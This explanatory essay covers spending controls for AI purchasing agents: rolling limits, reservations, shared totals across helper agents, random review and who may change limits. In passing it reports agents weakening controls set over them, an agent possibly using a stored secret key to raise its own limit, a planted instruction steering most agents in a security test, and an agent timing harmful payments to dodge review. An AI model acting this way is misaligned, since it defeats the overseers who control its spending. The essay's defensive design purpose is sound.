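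If the connection to the bank drops during a payment, the firm may not know whether the money has gone, and so whether to release the reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only when the action certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome stays unclear. The purchasing firm should likewise keep counting the $240 against the agent's limit unless the bank's records show that the payment failed. This may delay a legitimate purchase, but releasing the money too early would let the agent spend it twice.

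### Why the window should roll

If the total reset at midnight, the agent could make four $240 payments at 23:50 and four more at 00:10, spending $1,920 in twenty minutes. With a rolling window, each payment counts toward the total for 24 hours. Monday's first $240 payment drops out of the total at 09:00 on Tuesday, which makes room for one more $240 payment.

Some card limits reset at a fixed time. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a guide for businesses that issue cards through the payment company, all date-based intervals start at midnight UTC. That is four or five in the afternoon in California, so an agent there could spend one full day's limit before the reset and another before the office closes. But Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes the period as rolling, so a firm should test how its own cards behave.

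A limit of $1,000 per rolling day still allows up to $7,000 a week. One of Mohammadi's simulations spread a series of transactions over three periods, and limits that reset each period let 72 percent of the series through. Wang therefore adds a rolling seven-day limit and a monthly one. If the purchasing firm set a weekly limit of $2,500 and the agent kept making four payments of $240 a day, the software would hold the third payment on the third day.

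The agent can also spend the whole day's allowance in a few seconds. To slow it down, the firm would need a separate limit on payments per minute, much as trading firms limit how often a strategy can repeat.

### Counting payments that have not finished

Suppose ten copies of the agent each request a $240 payment in the same second. If the software counts only completed payments, all ten checks return a total of zero, and the firm spends $2,400. Cloudflare warns that its spending limits for AI models have this problem, because it records the cost of a request only after the request finishes. For the same reason, brokers have to count orders when they enter them.

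Reservations solve this only if the software checks the limit and reserves the amount in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, two requests can both pass the check before either has reserved anything. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with parallel agents sharing one allowance for AI model costs. The agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the shared counter, and never did with a properly locked one. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly to classify the causes. The reports can't show how common overruns are because they come from a search for failures.

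A firm has to reserve more money when the final price is uncertain. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the model calls cost, because the length of a model's answer isn't known in advance. An invoice has a fixed amount, so the purchasing firm would usually reserve exactly what it pays. Card purchases are less predictable, and Stripe notes that later tips and fees can push spending over a limit. If the firm reserved an extra 10 percent, or $264 for each $240 purchase, the agent couldn't make the fourth purchase until the first three had settled.

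Stopping agents only after losses appear is a poor substitute. Mohammadi tested a switch that halted a simulated group of agents once their losses reached the firm's tolerance. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the switch received loss data immediately, and 2.2 times when the data was delayed.

### One total for all the helpers

Giving each helper its own limit multiplies the total the firm allows. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a product for managing agents, does this by default, giving every agent an independent allowance unless the firm sets a different one for it.

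Mohammadi simulated a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The firm could tolerate $250,000 of losses over a trading day. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order was within its agent's limit, but the firm's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times. A limit on the agents' combined total kept exposure within the tolerance in all 300 runs. The simulation used invented prices and recovery rates, so the exact multiples mean little for a real firm, but the difference arises because individual limits don't cap the combined total.

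Agents also seem likely to make the same mistake together. Mohammadi examined records from a public security test in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, it led 84 percent of them to take the same outside action.

The firm could divide the allowance among the helpers in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, does this by subtracting each helper's allowance from its parent's, so the parent and helper can't both spend the same money. But if the firm divided $1,000 equally among five helpers, each would have $200 and none could make a $240 payment. Brokers that divide a customer's limit among exchanges have the same problem.

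A shared pool avoids this, but one faulty helper can use it all. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue group of agents cut another group's completed work to 48 percent. Limiting each group to 60 percent of the shared total raised that figure to 89 percent. The purchasing firm could similarly let the helpers share $1,000 but stop any one of them at $600.

European banks don't have to share totals in this way for contactless payments. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, decided that a bank should count card and phone payments separately, even when both draw on the same account. A bank using the €150 counter can therefore let a customer spend €200 with each, or €400 in total, before asking for identification. The person who asked the regulator about this argued that shared counters would require expensive new technology. They also argued that a thief could keep using a stolen card, because the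 counter for both would reset whenever the owner proved their identity on the phone. This is a good argument against sharing resets, but a firm can share a total without sharing resets by using a rolling window, where a payment stops counting only because time has passed.

### Finding related payments

A limit on the running total has to be high enough for a normal day's business, so a split purchase can fit under it. The firm can also keep a total for each task and require approval once it exceeds, say, $5,000. In the office example, the agent could buy the desks for $4,600, but the chairs would bring the total to $8,500, so the manager would see the purchase before the agent bought any laptops. The firm's software should create a label when an employee assigns the task and apply it to each payment, because an agent that wrote its own labels might treat the desks and chairs as separate tasks.

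This will delay large purchases the firm has already planned, unless the manager can approve the whole task in advance. It also requires records of who asked for what. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log of agents' actions may contain personal data and becomes an attractive target for attackers. For payments, the firm could store a task number with the amount and keep the employee's full request elsewhere.

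Grouping payments by recipient needs less information, since each payment already lists the supplier. But it would miss the laptops, which came from three shops, and raise false alarms about suppliers that bill for each delivery.

Counting repetitions helps catch a program stuck in a loop. If the firm held every fourth identical payment to the same supplier in a day, it could stop an agent that kept paying the same $40 bill long before the total reached $1,000. But this rule would also interrupt an employee buying twelve identical software licences one at a time, and changing each amount by a few cents would defeat it.

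### Random review below the threshold

The firm can also send a random sample of small payments to the manager. This works better against splitting than its cost suggests, because every extra payment is another chance of selection. Suppose that the manager catches 70 percent of the harmful payments in the sample, and that each catch is independent of the others:

| Harmful payments in the series | Chance of catching at least one, reviewing 5% | Chance of catching at least one, reviewing 10% |
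|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% |
| 12 | 35% | 58% |
| 50 | 83% | 97% |

Someone who splits a theft into fifty payments is therefore much more likely to be caught than someone who makes one. But random review does very little against a single small mistake. Using the earlier figures, if 1 payment in 1,000 is harmful, reviewing one $240 payment costs about $9 and prevents an average loss of about 17 cents. Random review is worth doing mainly because it can expose a series of split payments and lets the firm estimate how often its agent makes mistakes below the threshold.

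At 30 payments a day, a 5 percent sample adds about three reviews every two days. The firm could avoid delays by reviewing the sampled payments after they are made, but then it could stop only the remaining payments in a series. If the manager finds a problem, the software should show the other payments for that task and supplier.

### Looking for clusters

Payments may cluster just under $250 innocently, for example because a supplier charges $240 for its most popular product. American banks face the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told them that transactions near the $10,000 reporting threshold require a suspicious activity report only if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the threshold. A senior Treasury official had called it inefficient to spend so much time and money reporting legitimate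 businesses, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

The purchasing firm should therefore check about once a month for clusters of payments close to the limit, instead of holding each payment that comes close. Comparing these payments with those made before the firm introduced the limit would help, as it did for the Czech contracts.

### Who may change the limit

An agent may ask for a higher limit but should not be able to set one, just as a broker's customers can't adjust their own credit limits. Developers have already reported agents weakening controls set over them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the software around the agent fix the limits at the start of a session, and that they only decrease when one agent delegates to another.

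*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that an agent's protected actions stay within limits the user has issued, as long as all of them pass through a monitor that the agent can't control. A Stripe agent card may not meet that condition. Stripe lets a business loosen or remove the card's limits at any time, and Stripe's example requests use the business's secret key. If the business stores that key where the agent can read it, the agent may be able to change its own limit.

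In Wang's protocol, the owner must sign every change. Raising a budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, but adding a permitted recipient requires only an ordinary confirmation. The purchasing firm might want the stronger check for new recipients too, because one wrong account can be more dangerous than a slightly higher limit.

The employee waiting for the purchase shouldn't approve an increase in the limit. A finance manager could approve it, and the software could log the old and new limits, the reason, both people's names and the date the increase ends. Separate approval will sometimes delay an urgent purchase, but the manager can still approve that one payment without changing the limit.

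The firm needs the same control over other settings that can loosen a limit indirectly:

- **Overlapping rules.** Wang's protocol approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it, so adding a generous policy has the same effect as raising the limit. Stripe applies the strictest of its overlapping limits.
- **Payment labels.** Mohammadi's total counts refundable payments at less than their full value. When simulated attackers labelled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 percent of runs.
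- **Negative amounts.** An early version of *Concordat* accepted them, so a parent agent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.
- **Restarted counters.** When a firm using Redpanda gives an agent its own limit partway through a period, the agent's earlier spending still counts. A system that started again from zero would let the agent spend both limits.

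### Would secret limits work better?

People who don't know about the $250 limit can't deliberately stay under it. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the limit from suppliers, because a dishonest one could otherwise send bills for $249. The argument is much weaker for employees and agents, who can discover the limit by using the system. If the limit is a multiple of $10 up to $1,000, they can find it with seven test payments by halving the range each time.

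Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent accidental splitting either. The agent that bought desks, chairs and laptops separately would have done so whether or not it had been told the threshold. An agent that has the threshold in its instructions can ask for approval of the whole purchase at the start, and employees can plan for the delay.

A running total also depends much less on secrecy than a limit on each payment does. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer got all of it past the individual limits. The shared total let through only $459,000, however finely they divided it. (This is more than the $250,000 tolerance because the total counted each dollar as 52 cents, on the assumption that the firm would recover some of the money.)

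The firm should, however, keep its random choice of payments secret until it has made the payments. If the agent could predict which ones the manager would review, it could put the harmful ones among the payments the manager would not review.

### Harms that a total misses

Some harms don't add up the way payments do. Suppose an agent may disclose average salaries but not individual ones. It reports that ten employees earn an average of $60,000, and that nine of them earn an average of $58,000. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the tenth employee earns $78,000. Even a limit of two disclosures a day wouldn't prevent this.

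Database researchers have studied such attacks for decades. Surapani and colleagues caution that the standard defences, such as checking queries against each other or adding random noise to the answers, don't transfer directly to agents that combine emails, calendars and other records. Some of the options they list, such as labelling data and requiring approval for sensitive conclusions, are worth trying, but these measures make an agent less useful for legitimate research that combines sources.

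A total can also understate losses that happen together. Suppose the firm expects to recover 75 percent of any deposit it cancels, so it counts each deposit at a quarter of its value or a little more. If all the suppliers fail in the same week, the firm may recover far less. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared event that cut average recovery from 75 to 25 percent pushed losses over the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, even though the recorded total stayed within its limit.

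Activity spread across unconnected organisations is harder still to limit, because nobody tracks the total. FinCEN explains that under American law, a series of cash deposits can count as structuring even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 in a day. But each bank may have no reason to suspect anything. Companies could warn each other about agents, though *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) leaves open whether a warning can be short enough to protect business secrets and still be informative to the company that receives it.

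A fraudster could send a fake $200 invoice to 500 firms, each with its own purchasing agent. If every agent paid, the fraudster would collect $100,000, while each firm's total would rise by only $200. The bank that received all 500 payments would be much more likely to notice than any one firm.
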